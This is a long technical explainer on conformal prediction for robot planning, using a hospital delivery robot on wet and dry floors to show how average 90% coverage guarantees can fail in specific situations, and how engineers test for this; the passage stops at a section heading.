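# Reliable for this situation or only on average: prediction and uncertainty in robot control

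## How robots use predictions, and what a 90% guarantee says

Robots that move among people plan from predictions. A wheeled robot that carries meals and laundry through a hospital has to brake before it reaches a wall, so its software predicts where each possible command would take it. A component called the planner then compares these outcomes and chooses a command. Since no prediction is exact, engineers add a safety margin to it before the planner uses it. Many now size that margin with statistical methods that have a stated reliability, usually 90% or 95%. This figure is an average over many situations, and it is harder to establish whether it also holds in the robot's current situation.

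Every day, the hospital robot must stop short of people and walls on floors that are dry most of the time and wet after cleaning. Its wheels grip a dry floor, so the braking distance barely changes from one stop to the next. When the floor is wet, the wheels slip and the robot slides further, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot.

Engineers can measure this kind of difference. Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, drove a skid-steer robot over five floor surfaces with different traction. A skid-steer robot turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. They repeatedly accelerated and reversed it to make the wheels slip, then compared the speed computed from wheel rotation with the speed computed from inertial sensors. The mismatch matters for more than braking, because a robot that estimates its position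 by counting wheel turns will get its position wrong whenever the wheels turn without gripping.

### What the robot predicts

A robot predicts its own motion with a dynamics model, which takes the robot's current state (position and velocity) and a command and returns the next state. The usual model for a wheeled robot assumes that the wheels never slip. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, Marques and Berenson (2024) point out that this assumption may be fine for slow driving on dry pavement but wrong at high speed or on a slippery surface.

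The robot also has to predict the movements of other agents, such as a nurse crossing the corridor, and it has no physical model for this. Engineers train a neural network on recorded walking paths and use it to predict how the path observed so far will continue. The robot also needs estimates of fixed obstacles and the ground, because a camera shows only approximately where a bed ends. *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) describes a planner that guides a simulated two-legged robot over rough terrain, using intervals for the terrain's height instead of single values.

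In each of these cases, a prediction region is more useful to the planner than a single predicted point. A prediction region is a set of outcomes, such as a disc on the floor plan, that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability. Its coverage is the actual probability that it contains the true outcome. The accepted probability of a miss is the miscoverage level, α, so α = 0.1 means a 90% coverage target.

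Predictions can be wrong because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as a gust of wind or an uneven patch of floor, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model, which more data can in principle reduce. *Lies We Can Trust* (2025), a paper on robot motion models, lists sources of epistemic uncertainty that include new terrain, wear, delays between command and movement, and simplifications like the no-slip assumption. The two kinds can overlap, as they do on a wet hospital floor. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, give wheel slip as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, but they illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a car model tuned for normal roads and then used on ice.

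Many learned models output their own uncertainty estimates, but a region that a model labels "90%" is not guaranteed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Calibration checks the label against measured errors and corrects it. This does not require separating aleatoric from epistemic error, since a measured error contains both.

### From a region to a constraint

The engineer wants the planner to keep the robot safe with at least a chosen probability. If $S$ is the set of safe states and $Y$ is the robot's next state, the requirement is $P(Y \in S) \ge 1-\alpha$. The planner cannot check this directly because nobody knows the distribution of $Y$. In their 2024 paper, Marques and Berenson replace it with two conditions that the planner can work with. A prediction region $C$ must contain $Y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and all of $C$ must lie inside $S$. Together these conditions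 imply the original requirement, but they are stricter because an outcome outside $C$ may still be safe. The robot therefore gives up some room it could have used.

For a person in the corridor the arithmetic is short. Suppose the robot must stay 0.5 m away from her, and the prediction region is a disc of radius 0.3 m around her predicted position. The planner then keeps the robot 0.8 m from the predicted position. If she really is inside the disc, the true distance is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 m. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, write the general rule as

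$$c(x, \hat{y}) \ge L\,q .$$

Here $c$ is a function that is non-negative when the robot at $x$ is safe, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted position of the other agent, and $q$ is the radius of the region. The constant $L$ limits how fast $c$ can change as the other agent moves, and equals 1 when $c$ is a plain distance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) states the same idea for regions of any shape by requiring the safety condition to hold for every outcome in the region.

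A margin can also shrink a target. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, includes an example in which a simulated robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places, which it locates with noisy sensors. The planner steers the robot to within $0.6 - q$ units of each measured location, where $q$ bounds the sensor error.

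Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach, so their regions grow. A robot that fixed its whole route at the start would have to allow for very large regions later in the trip. Model predictive control avoids this by replanning at every time step. The robot senses its surroundings, predicts several steps ahead, and solves for the best sequence of commands that satisfies all the constraints. It carries out only the first command, then starts over with new observations.

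Lindemann and Cleaveland's group compared the two ways of planning in a simulation with three pedestrians and a target of 95% for the whole run. They scored each run by a sum of squared speeds, which also stood in for distance travelled, with lower scores being better. Over 500 test runs, the average score was 414 with a plan fixed at the start and 367.1 with replanning. In a second simulation, of a self-driving car at an intersection with four pedestrians, no plan fixed at the start could satisfy the constraints. The replanning controller violated the safety distance in 1 run out of 100, well below the 5 that the 95% target allows. This is not a clean test of the theorem, because the group let the controller exceed its constraints slightly where no solution existed and used the smallest of several similar margins. The theorem also assumes that pedestrians walk the same way whatever the car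 does.

If the margins are very wide, the regions around several people can overlap across the corridor, leaving no path that satisfies the constraints. The robot then stands still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. So the engineer wants the smallest margin that still achieves the guaranteed percentage.

### Split conformal prediction, with 19 errors

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set the size of its prediction regions, and guarantees their coverage on average without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) traces the name and the core theory to work by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer. Robotics mostly uses the split version, which trains the predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on another. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of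 Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the procedure, which works as follows for the hospital robot's predictor of braking distance:

1. **Hold data out.** The engineers train the predictor on some recorded stops and set 19 others aside. These 19 are the calibration set, and the predictor must not have seen them, since errors on training data tend to be too small.
2. **Compute a score for each.** The nonconformity score is a number for how wrong a prediction was. Here it is the absolute difference between predicted and actual braking distance, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$.
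3. **Rank the scores.** Say that in centimetres they come out as 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.3, 4.7, 5.2, 5.8, 6.5, 7.4, 9.1, 12.0 and 17.5.
4. **Take the quantile.** With $n$ scores the margin $q$ is the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 19$ and α = 0.1 the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 12.0 cm.
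5. **Build the region.** It contains every outcome whose score would be at most $q$, which here means the predicted distance plus or minus 12 cm. When the predictor returns 60 cm, the region runs from 48 to 72 cm, and the planner must start braking with at least 72 cm left before the wall.

This works because of how the errors rank, regardless of how braking works. If the twentieth stop is of the same kind as the 19 before it, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1st (smallest) to 20th (largest) among all 20 errors. The new error exceeds 12.0 cm only if at least 18 of the old errors are smaller, which means it ranks 19th or 20th. At the other 18 ranks it stays within the margin, so the probability of staying within the margin is 18/20, or 90%.

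The $n+1$ in the formula counts the new error along with the old ones. Leaving it out can make the margin too small, especially in small samples. With 10 calibration errors and a 90% target, it would put the margin at the ninth smallest error, which by the same count of ranks gives only 9/11, or about 82%. The full formula puts it at the tenth, which gives 10/11. With 8 errors, the margin would have to be the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity. In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues use this to show that a finite margin needs at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ calibration points, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

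Coverage also does not exceed the target by much. Sun gives the proof that, when no two scores are equal, coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha + 1/(n+1)$. These bounds hold however good or bad the predictor is. A poor predictor makes large errors, so its region is wide, but the region still covers at the stated rate. This is much of the appeal for robotics, where the predictor is often a neural network that nobody can analyse.

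### Where exchangeability enters

The argument depends on each rank having probability 1/20, which exchangeability justifies. Data are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order, so that for every reordering σ the sequence $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(20)})$ has the same distribution as $(Z_1, \dots, Z_{20})$. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one fixed distribution.

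For the robot, whether the condition holds depends on how the engineers collected the 19 stops. If they picked them at random from ordinary working weeks, with wet floors as frequent as they are in service, and the twentieth stop comes from the same mixture, then its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 and the 90% guarantee holds. If they recorded all 19 on a dry test track and the twentieth happens on a wet ward, its error will probably be the largest of the 20, and the rank argument no longer applies. Marques and Berenson (2026) give the example of icy roads, which can be judged from the calibration data only if the data include some driving on ice.

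Suppose the engineers did everything right, and the robot's camera detects that the floor ahead is wet. The margin is still 12 cm. The 20 errors are exchangeable over the full mixture of stops, but not given that the twentieth stop is on a wet floor, because most of the other 19 were on dry floors.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

"90% coverage" can therefore mean two different things. Here, $X_{n+1}$ is the robot's description of the new situation before it acts, $Y_{n+1}$ is the outcome, and $C(X_{n+1})$ is the prediction region.

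| | Marginal coverage | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$ | $P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every $x$ |
| Situation | drawn at random along with the outcome | fixed at $x$ |
| For the robot, with α = 0.1 | at least 90% of stops, all floors taken together | at least 90% of stops on this floor, at this speed, with this load |

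Split conformal prediction provides the guarantee in the left-hand column, marginal coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a paper on the theory of prediction, explains that marginal coverage averages over both the calibration data and the new test point, while conditional coverage, in the right-hand column, has to hold at every $x$. Conditional coverage implies marginal coverage, since an average of numbers that are all at least 0.9 is at least 0.9. But a region can reach 90% overall and still fail far more often on wet floors. Conditional coverage would be more useful to a planner, but *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that it is impossible to achieve in general without additional assumptions.

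Conditional coverage is also limited by what the description $x$ includes. If the robot records its speed and load but cannot tell a wet floor from a dry one, even perfect conditional coverage would average over wet and dry floors at that speed and load.

High coverage alone is easy to get, because a region that contains every possible outcome never misses on any floor. Marques and Berenson (2024) mention this as one reason why marginal coverage by itself is of limited use to robots. Another is that a single $q$ for all inputs gives the planner no basis for preferring a dry route to a wet one.

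Experiments that confirm a marginal guarantee test only the average. For the simulated robot with noisy sensors, Lindemann and Zhao's group repeated the procedure 500 times with a 95% target, drawing a fresh calibration set and a fresh test case each time. With calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, the sensor error stayed within the margin in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions. The scatter around 95% is about what chance produces in 500 trials. Lindemann and colleagues caution that if the scores measure a robot's performance over many runs, the guarantee holds on average over those runs, not for an individual one.

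The hospital robot makes each stop on one particular floor, using a margin computed from the one calibration set its engineers collected. Anyone relying on the 90% guarantee needs to know what that probability is averaged over.

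## How an average guarantee can leave one situation unprotected

Suppose that 90% of the hospital robot's stops happen on dry floors and 10% on wet floors, and that the engineers use the same 12 cm margin for both. On dry floors the braking distance stays within the margin in 97% of stops. On wet floors it does so in only 27%. Overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.27 = 0.873 + 0.027 = 0.90,$$

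so the 90% guarantee holds. Out of 1,000 stops, 100 end outside the prediction region, which is exactly what α = 0.1 allows. But 73 of those misses occur among the 100 stops on wet floors.

Suppose 90% coverage requires a 9 cm margin on dry floors and a 30 cm margin on wet floors. The shared 12 cm margin is then 3 cm wider than necessary for most of the day and 18 cm too narrow after cleaning. A shared margin is also too narrow for any other group with a higher share of large errors than the pooled data. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a paper on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, attributes the low coverage of some high-risk patients partly to this cause.

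Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix the problem. As the engineers record more stops, the margin settles at the 90th percentile of all the errors taken together, and coverage on wet floors settles at the share of wet-floor errors that fall within that margin. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove more generally that coverage in each situation converges to a fixed value, which need not be 90%, if the predictor stabilises as its training data grow and the errors are reasonably well behaved.

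The overall figure also depends on how often the floors are wet. In a week with more cleaning, when 30% of stops are on wet floors, the same margin covers only 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 76% of all stops.

### How often the region can miss in a rare situation

The wet floor is close to the worst case, and a short derivation shows how bad that case can be. Let $p$ be a group's share of all situations, $m_G$ the miss rate within the group and $m_R$ the miss rate everywhere else. The marginal guarantee limits only their weighted average:

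$$p\,m_G + (1-p)\,m_R \le \alpha .$$

Since $m_R$ cannot be negative, $p\,m_G$ is at most α. A miss rate also cannot exceed 1, so

$$m_G \le \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{p}\right).$$

The group reaches this limit when all the misses fall in it. Under a 90% guarantee, a group that makes up half the data can have a miss rate as high as 20%. If the group's share is α or less, the limit is 1 and the guarantee gives the group no protection. Wet floors make up exactly 10% of the stops, so the region could miss on every one of them and still reach 90% overall, as long as it never missed on a dry floor.

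Engineers can also use the bound to choose α, setting it to $0.1\,p$ if they want a miss rate of at most 10% within a group. This makes the margin much wider and requires more calibration data, since the minimum of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ calibration points rises as α falls.

| Group's share of situations | Highest possible miss rate in the group at α = 0.1 | α that keeps this rate at 10% or less | Fewest calibration points |
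|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.05 | 19 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.02 | 49 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.002 | 499 |

With 99 calibration stops and α = 0.01, the margin is the largest of the 99 errors. One long slide on a wet floor would then set the margin for every dry corridor in the hospital. The engineers also have to know what share of stops the group makes up, and that share has to stay the same in service.

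### Image classifiers that miss whole classes

Such a failure is possible under an average guarantee, but not inevitable. The clearest recent measurements come from image recognition, where the calibration procedure is the same but the prediction region is a set of labels. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) audits three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP). These models classify an image by comparing it with text labels, and "zero-shot" means that they get no extra training on those labels.

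Sharma and Dutta calibrated each model at a 90% target on half of 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes, then tested it on the other half and on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each class. They averaged the results over ten random splits. On the drawings, marginal coverage, the share of all label sets that contained the right answer, was about 0.86 for all three model families. But coverage was below 0.70 in 10% to 12% of the classes, and zero in the worst class.

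With only 50 images per class, some classes will always look bad by chance. To check whether chance could explain why more than 100 of the 1,000 classes had coverage below 70%, Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor that truly covers every class at 90%. Essentially none of its classes fell below 70%. By the binomial formula, a class with true coverage of 90% would fall that low less than once in 50,000 tries.

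The drawings differ from the calibration photographs, so the data are not exchangeable and the conformal guarantee does not apply. This explains why average coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.86. It does not fully explain the failing classes, because the worst class had coverage of only about 0.20 even on the photographs, where the guarantee did apply. With about 25 test photographs per class, chance alone would put the lowest of 1,000 classes at roughly 0.65. The guarantee can still hold on average because each class makes up a thousandth of the data, far below α, so a class with no coverage lowers the average by only a tenth of a percentage point.

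The average stayed high because of the easy images. When the model's first guess was correct, its label set contained the right answer 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% when the first guess was wrong. Classes that the model often got wrong on drawings therefore tended to have low coverage there (rank correlation of about 0.7). But accuracy, confidence and coverage on the photographs barely predicted which classes would fail on the drawings (correlations of 0.06 to 0.19). Similarly, a roboticist could not identify the dangerous floors from data recorded elsewhere.

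Sharma and Dutta also tried several remedies. Raising the target to 99.9% lifted coverage of CLIP's worst class on the drawings only to 0.31, and the label sets then contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 classes. Larger models were more accurate but still left 10% to 13% of classes below 0.70. Setting a separate threshold for each class, computed from photographs, raised the worst class on photographs to just over 0.5 but left the worst class on drawings at zero. Only using labelled drawings of every class helped much, and CLIP's worst class then reached 0.75, still short of the target.

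The audit measured only coverage, not how much harm these misses would do. Sharma and Dutta also note that they cannot fully separate how much of the failure comes from calibration and how much from the models being bad at certain drawings. The result is the same for someone relying on the 90% figure, whichever the cause.

### What a wrong margin does to the robot's behaviour

A margin that is too small lets the robot drive too fast for the floor. If it starts braking 72 cm from the wall on a wet floor where it needs 85 cm to stop, it hits the wall while still moving. The planner does not slow the robot down beforehand, because the plan satisfies every constraint it checks. Replanning at each time step does not help much, because the robot is already sliding by the time the sensors show the slip. Some misses are harmless, such as when the robot stops short of the predicted point or slides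 where nobody is standing.

A margin that is too large keeps the robot out of gaps it could safely use. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a paper on robot navigation with learned perception, calibrated the margin for a four-legged robot using 400 simulated rooms containing chairs. With an allowed misdetection rate of 15%, the margin was 0.75 m. A planner that adds 0.75 m around each of two chairs treats a gap of 1.5 m between them as closed, so the robot takes a detour, or stops if there isn't one. If only a few cluttered rooms need the full 0.75 m, the margin restricts the robot unnecessarily in all the others.

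A single margin also doesn't show which route is more predictable. Suppose the robot can reach a ward by 40 m of dry corridor or 35 m of freshly mopped corridor. With a 12 cm margin on both routes, the planner picks the shorter, wet one. A planner that always looks for the fastest plan may even favour places where the margin is too small. With margins of 9 cm for the dry corridor and 30 cm for the wet one, the planner could choose the dry corridor or at least slow down on the wet one. In simulations by Marques and Berenson, a robot with locally calibrated uncertainty did slow down where its motion was harder to predict.

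A group at the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute first looked for an effect of these errors on planning in self-driving and found almost none. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues (2024) gave the same planner forecasts of other vehicles from two neural networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU. The networks share a design, but HAICU also receives the perception system's uncertainty about each object's type. HAICU's forecasts were clearly better, with an average position error of 0.96 m against 1.11 m, counting only the best of five sampled forecasts. Yet the resulting plans deviated from the recorded human driving by almost the same amount, 0.449 m and 0.454 m.

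The test was open-loop, meaning that the group returned the car to its recorded position after every time step. A poor decision therefore could not lead to a worse position, which made it hard for bad forecasts to do damage. Ivanovic and colleagues add that the wrong forecasts were mostly for vehicles that posed no threat to the car, and that both networks predicted the next step equally well. They concluded that a planner can be robust to miscalibrated forecasts, especially if the first predicted step is accurate.

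Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, then repeated the comparison in closed loop, where the simulated car's decisions affect what happens next and the other vehicles react to it. They used the nuPlan driving benchmark, which combines progress, comfort and safety in one score. With 8-second forecasts, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. The average time to collision was 2.52 seconds with HAICU and 1.19 seconds with Trajectron++.

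On this benchmark the two networks had the same average calibration error at 8 seconds, 0.13. This error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies across all forecasts, so an engineer could not have used it to tell which network was safer to plan with. HAICU did much better on a different measure, the probability it gave to what each vehicle actually did. In one illustrated scene, Trajectron++ did not predict that a vehicle behind might turn right. The planner kept the car out of areas the vehicle never entered but still allowed it to move in the dangerous direction.

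Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole forecast distribution matters more for such a planner than the accuracy of the best guess. Their baseline makes this less certain. The baseline predicted that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction, and it gave far lower probabilities to what actually happened than either network did. It still scored 0.72, well above Trajectron++. They explain that vehicles in many nuPlan scenarios do move at nearly constant speed, which suggests that accurate best guesses can make up for a poor distribution.

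They also multiplied HAICU's forecast covariances, which set the size of the avoidance regions, by factors from 1/4 to 5. At a quarter of the original covariances, the car's progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and the time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. This agrees with the expected trade-off between progress and safety margin, but the differences are about the size of their standard errors, and making the regions larger than the original did not increase the time to collision. The experiment is therefore too noisy to establish the trade-off. Both studies show how a badly placed region affects driving, but neither measured coverage in separate situations, so they don't show how often an average guarantee produces such a region.

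### Testing one situation at a time

The most direct test is to repeat one situation. The engineers fix the floor, speed and load, let the robot brake many times, and count how often it ends outside the region. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds a robot's failure probability using repeated runs in a simulator or on a physical robot. The bound is equivalent to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for counts of successes and failures.

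When no run fails, the calculation is simple. If the true success rate in this situation were 90% or lower, the chance of 22 successes in a row would be at most $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$. So 22 failure-free runs support a success rate above 90% with 90% confidence. With 21 runs the chance is 0.109, which is slightly too high. If one run fails, the engineers need 38 runs in total to support the same claim. Stricter claims need many more:

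| Success rate to support in one situation | Failure-free runs, 90% confidence | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |

The runs must be independent and come from the same conditions, which is hard to arrange on a wet floor because it dries between the first stop and the last. A simulator can restore the same state thousands of times, but then the result depends on whether its model of wet friction is right.

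For the hospital robot, 22 runs on wet floors would be more than enough to expose the problem. At 27% coverage, three wet stops in a row would all stay within the margin only about 2% of the time. It is harder to know that wet floors are the situation to test. Five floors, four speeds and three loads make 60 combinations, and testing each one 22 times would take 1,320 runs.

Each of the 60 claims also has up to a 10% chance of being wrongly accepted, so a few bad combinations could pass by luck. The simplest correction divides that 10% by the number of claims, which raises the requirement from 22 to 61 failure-free runs per combination, or 3,660 in all. Vincent and colleagues show that a similar correction is necessary when engineers compare several control policies and keep the one with the best bound.

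### Searching the test data for weak spots

Engineers who cannot do this can divide the test data they already have. They sort the recorded stops into slices, for example by floor or speed, and compute the coverage in each. This works well when there are few slices and each has plenty of data, but ten features with three levels each would give 59,049 slices, most of them empty. It also fails if the robot never recorded the feature that matters, such as whether the floor was wet.

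Worst-slice coverage replaces the hand-picked slices with a search. A slice is a band of situations, $a \le v^\top x \le b$, where $v$ is a direction in feature space. If $v$ picks out speed alone, the band is a range of speeds. A program tries many directions and bands and reports the lowest coverage it finds. To avoid slices with very little data, it considers only bands above a minimum size, which *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) sets at 10% of the test samples. The search therefore cannot isolate any group rarer than 10%, and with a 90% target, those are exactly the groups that the α/p bound leaves unprotected.

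Checking many slices for the lowest coverage will turn up a low number even when nothing is wrong. If 20 independent slices all have the right coverage and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. Coverage measured on small slices also varies a lot from one sample to the next. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), 12 groups of survey respondents had average coverage between 0.867 and 0.923 over 100 random splits of the data, a spread of 5.6 percentage points. Within a single split, the gap between the best and worst group averaged 13.5 points. Someone who saw only one split could easily mistake noise for a serious failure.

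*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* measures how misleading the search for the worst slice can be. It uses simulated data with eight features, only one of which affects the size of the errors, to compare ordinary conformal regions with ideal regions that cover 90% in every situation by construction. With 1,500 test points, worst-slice coverage was 0.74 for the ordinary regions and 0.79 for the ideal ones, so the test indicated a problem in both cases. It still performed poorly with 50,000 points. Slices made by automatic clustering had the opposite weakness and showed hardly any difference between the ordinary and ideal regions.

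A low worst-slice figure is therefore more informative when compared with the figures for other methods on the same data. In *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024), split conformal prediction had worst-slice coverage of about 0.8 on a dataset about crime in US communities, with overall coverage near 0.9. Three methods designed to adapt to the situation came close to 0.9 in the same worst-slice test, which makes the 0.8 less likely to be a false alarm. Engineers can also search for the worst slice in one half of the test data and measure its coverage in the other half, so that the search doesn't bias the measurement by picking out an unlucky sample.

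A newer test trains a classifier to predict, from the description of the situation, whether the region will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better on average than always answering "90%". A classifier that does better than this on data it was not trained on is evidence that coverage varies. In the simulation with eight features, this method estimated that coverage for the ordinary regions deviated from 90% by an average of 9.1 percentage points, close to the true 9.8. For the ideal regions, it estimated a deviation of about zero. Zhou and colleagues use a similar classifier and report separate numbers for coverage below and above the target. A roboticist would read the first as a safety risk and the second as wasted space.

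These classifiers can miss problems too. Zhou and colleagues warn that learning how coverage varies may in general be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes in every situation. A classifier that fails to beat the constant may be too weak or have too little data. If only 3 of the 1,500 test stops were on a wet floor, the classifier would have almost no data for learning how coverage differs there.

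## Averages over calibration sets, time steps and software modules

Even if the hospital robot always braked on the same floor, at the same speed and with the same load, its 90% guarantee would still hold only on average. The engineers computed the 12 cm margin from one set of 19 stops, but the guarantee averages over all the sets they could have collected. The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time, while the robot makes hundreds on the way to a ward. And it applies to the output of one piece of software, while the planner often combines outputs from several.

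### The calibration set the engineers happened to collect

Once the engineers have their 19 errors, the margin is a fixed number and so is its true coverage. They don't know that coverage, but they can work out how it varies from one calibration set to another. Let $F(s)$ be the share of all possible errors that are no larger than $s$, so that a margin $q$ has coverage $F(q)$. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the values $F(s_1), \dots, F(s_n)$ are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The margin is the $k$-th smallest error, so its coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

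$$F(q) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The mean is $k/(n+1)$, which for 19 errors is the familiar 18/20. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}} .$$

With 100 errors and a 90% target, $k$ is 91 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{910/(101^2 \times 102)} \approx 0.03$, or 3 percentage points. With 1,000 errors, $k$ is 901 and the standard deviation is just under 1 point. The last two columns below come from the binomial formula, because coverage falls below, say, 85% exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration errors are among the smallest 85% of all errors.

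| Calibration errors | Margin | Standard deviation of coverage | Sets with coverage below 90% | Sets with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 3.0 points | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 0.9 points | 48% | under 0.01% |

More data makes a large shortfall less likely, but almost half of calibration sets still give slightly less than 90%, because the formula is designed to give 90% on average. The engineers cannot tell from the errors whether their set is one of these.

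Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, also note that the actual coverage for any fixed calibration set may lie above or below the target. Their paper concerns a learned safety filter, a program that overrides the robot's normal controller when it predicts danger. An experiment that draws a new calibration set for every test case cannot show this variation in coverage. In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the simulated robot with noisy sensors. They checked each of 500 calibration sets against 500 test cases and plotted the resulting coverages, whose distribution should approach the Beta curve as the numbers of sets and test cases grow.

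### Asking for a good calibration set with high probability

Engineers who want more than an average over calibration sets can ask for a guarantee with two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{cal}}\Big( P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha \Big) \ge 1-\beta .$$

The inner probability is the coverage of the margin actually used, and the outer probability is the chance of collecting a calibration set that makes this coverage high enough. With α = β = 0.1, at least nine out of ten calibration sets must give at least 90% coverage.

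Meeting this target requires a larger margin. The simplest method in the survey, which goes back to Vovk, takes the quantile at level $1-\alpha+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$ instead of $1-\alpha$. For 1,000 errors this level is 93.4%, so the margin becomes the 935th smallest error instead of the 901st. For 100 errors the level exceeds 100% and the margin is infinite. Working directly from the Beta distribution gives a smaller margin, the 95th smallest of 100 errors or the 913th of 1,000. The smallest calibration set that can meet the target has 22 errors, with the largest as the margin, because $0.9^{22}$ is just under 0.1.

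The simple recipe is especially conservative when α is small, because its correction doesn't depend on α. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) proves a bound whose main term is of order $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, the same order as the standard deviation of the Beta distribution. With 1,000 errors in each calibration set, the older bound limits the shortfall in coverage to 3.4 points at any target for nine sets out of ten. Duchi's bound limits it to 2.4 points at a 90% target and 1.0 point at 99%.

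For a single margin, an engineer still does better with the exact Beta distribution, which gives a shortfall of about 1.3 points at the 90% target. Duchi's bound is more useful when margins differ between groups of situations, because its argument extends to that case and the simple Beta formula does not apply. A guarantee for one calibration set does not by itself ensure coverage on wet floors, because the coverage in the formula is still averaged over all stops.

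### Certifying a controller from counted failures

Some control engineers have also used the two-probability guarantee to certify that a finished controller is safe. They run the controller many times, record whether each run was safe, and use the conformal theorem to bound the failure probability. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this does not give a valid safety guarantee.

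Coppola and Mazo's example has only two runs. Let $b$ be the true failure probability and $E$ the highest acceptable one. The conformal method predicts "safe" unless both runs fail. If both fail, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $E^2$ over the two runs, the prediction is right about the next run at least $1-E$ of the time. If the controller is too dangerous ($b > E$), the prediction "safe" is wrong too often, so the method reaches the required $1-E$ only when both runs fail, which has probability $b^2$. Since $b^2$ is larger than $E^2$, the theorem holds, but only because of the uninformative prediction "safe or unsafe". Coppola and Mazo argue that the theorem describes how often the prediction set is good enough and does not estimate $b$, so one failure in two runs does not justify concluding that $b \le E$ with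 confidence $E^2$. They recommend binomial confidence intervals such as Clopper–Pearson instead.

In this example, though, the recommended method gives the same number. At confidence $E^2$, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for one failure in two runs is exactly $E$. When $b > E$, this bound too is correct only if both runs fail, in which case it equals 1 and is uninformative. The example is therefore stronger evidence that the conformal theorem was not built for this question than that the resulting number is wrong. The practical danger is choosing the theorem's levels after seeing the data, which the theorem does not allow and which Coppola and Mazo found in one of the papers they criticise. A binomial interval, by contrast, is designed to be computed from whatever number of failures occurs.

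They also reject Vincent and colleagues' claim that the conformal bound reduces to Clopper–Pearson for failure counts. This dispute does not affect the figure of 22 failure-free runs for a 90% success rate, because that figure follows directly from the binomial formula.

### From one time step to a whole run

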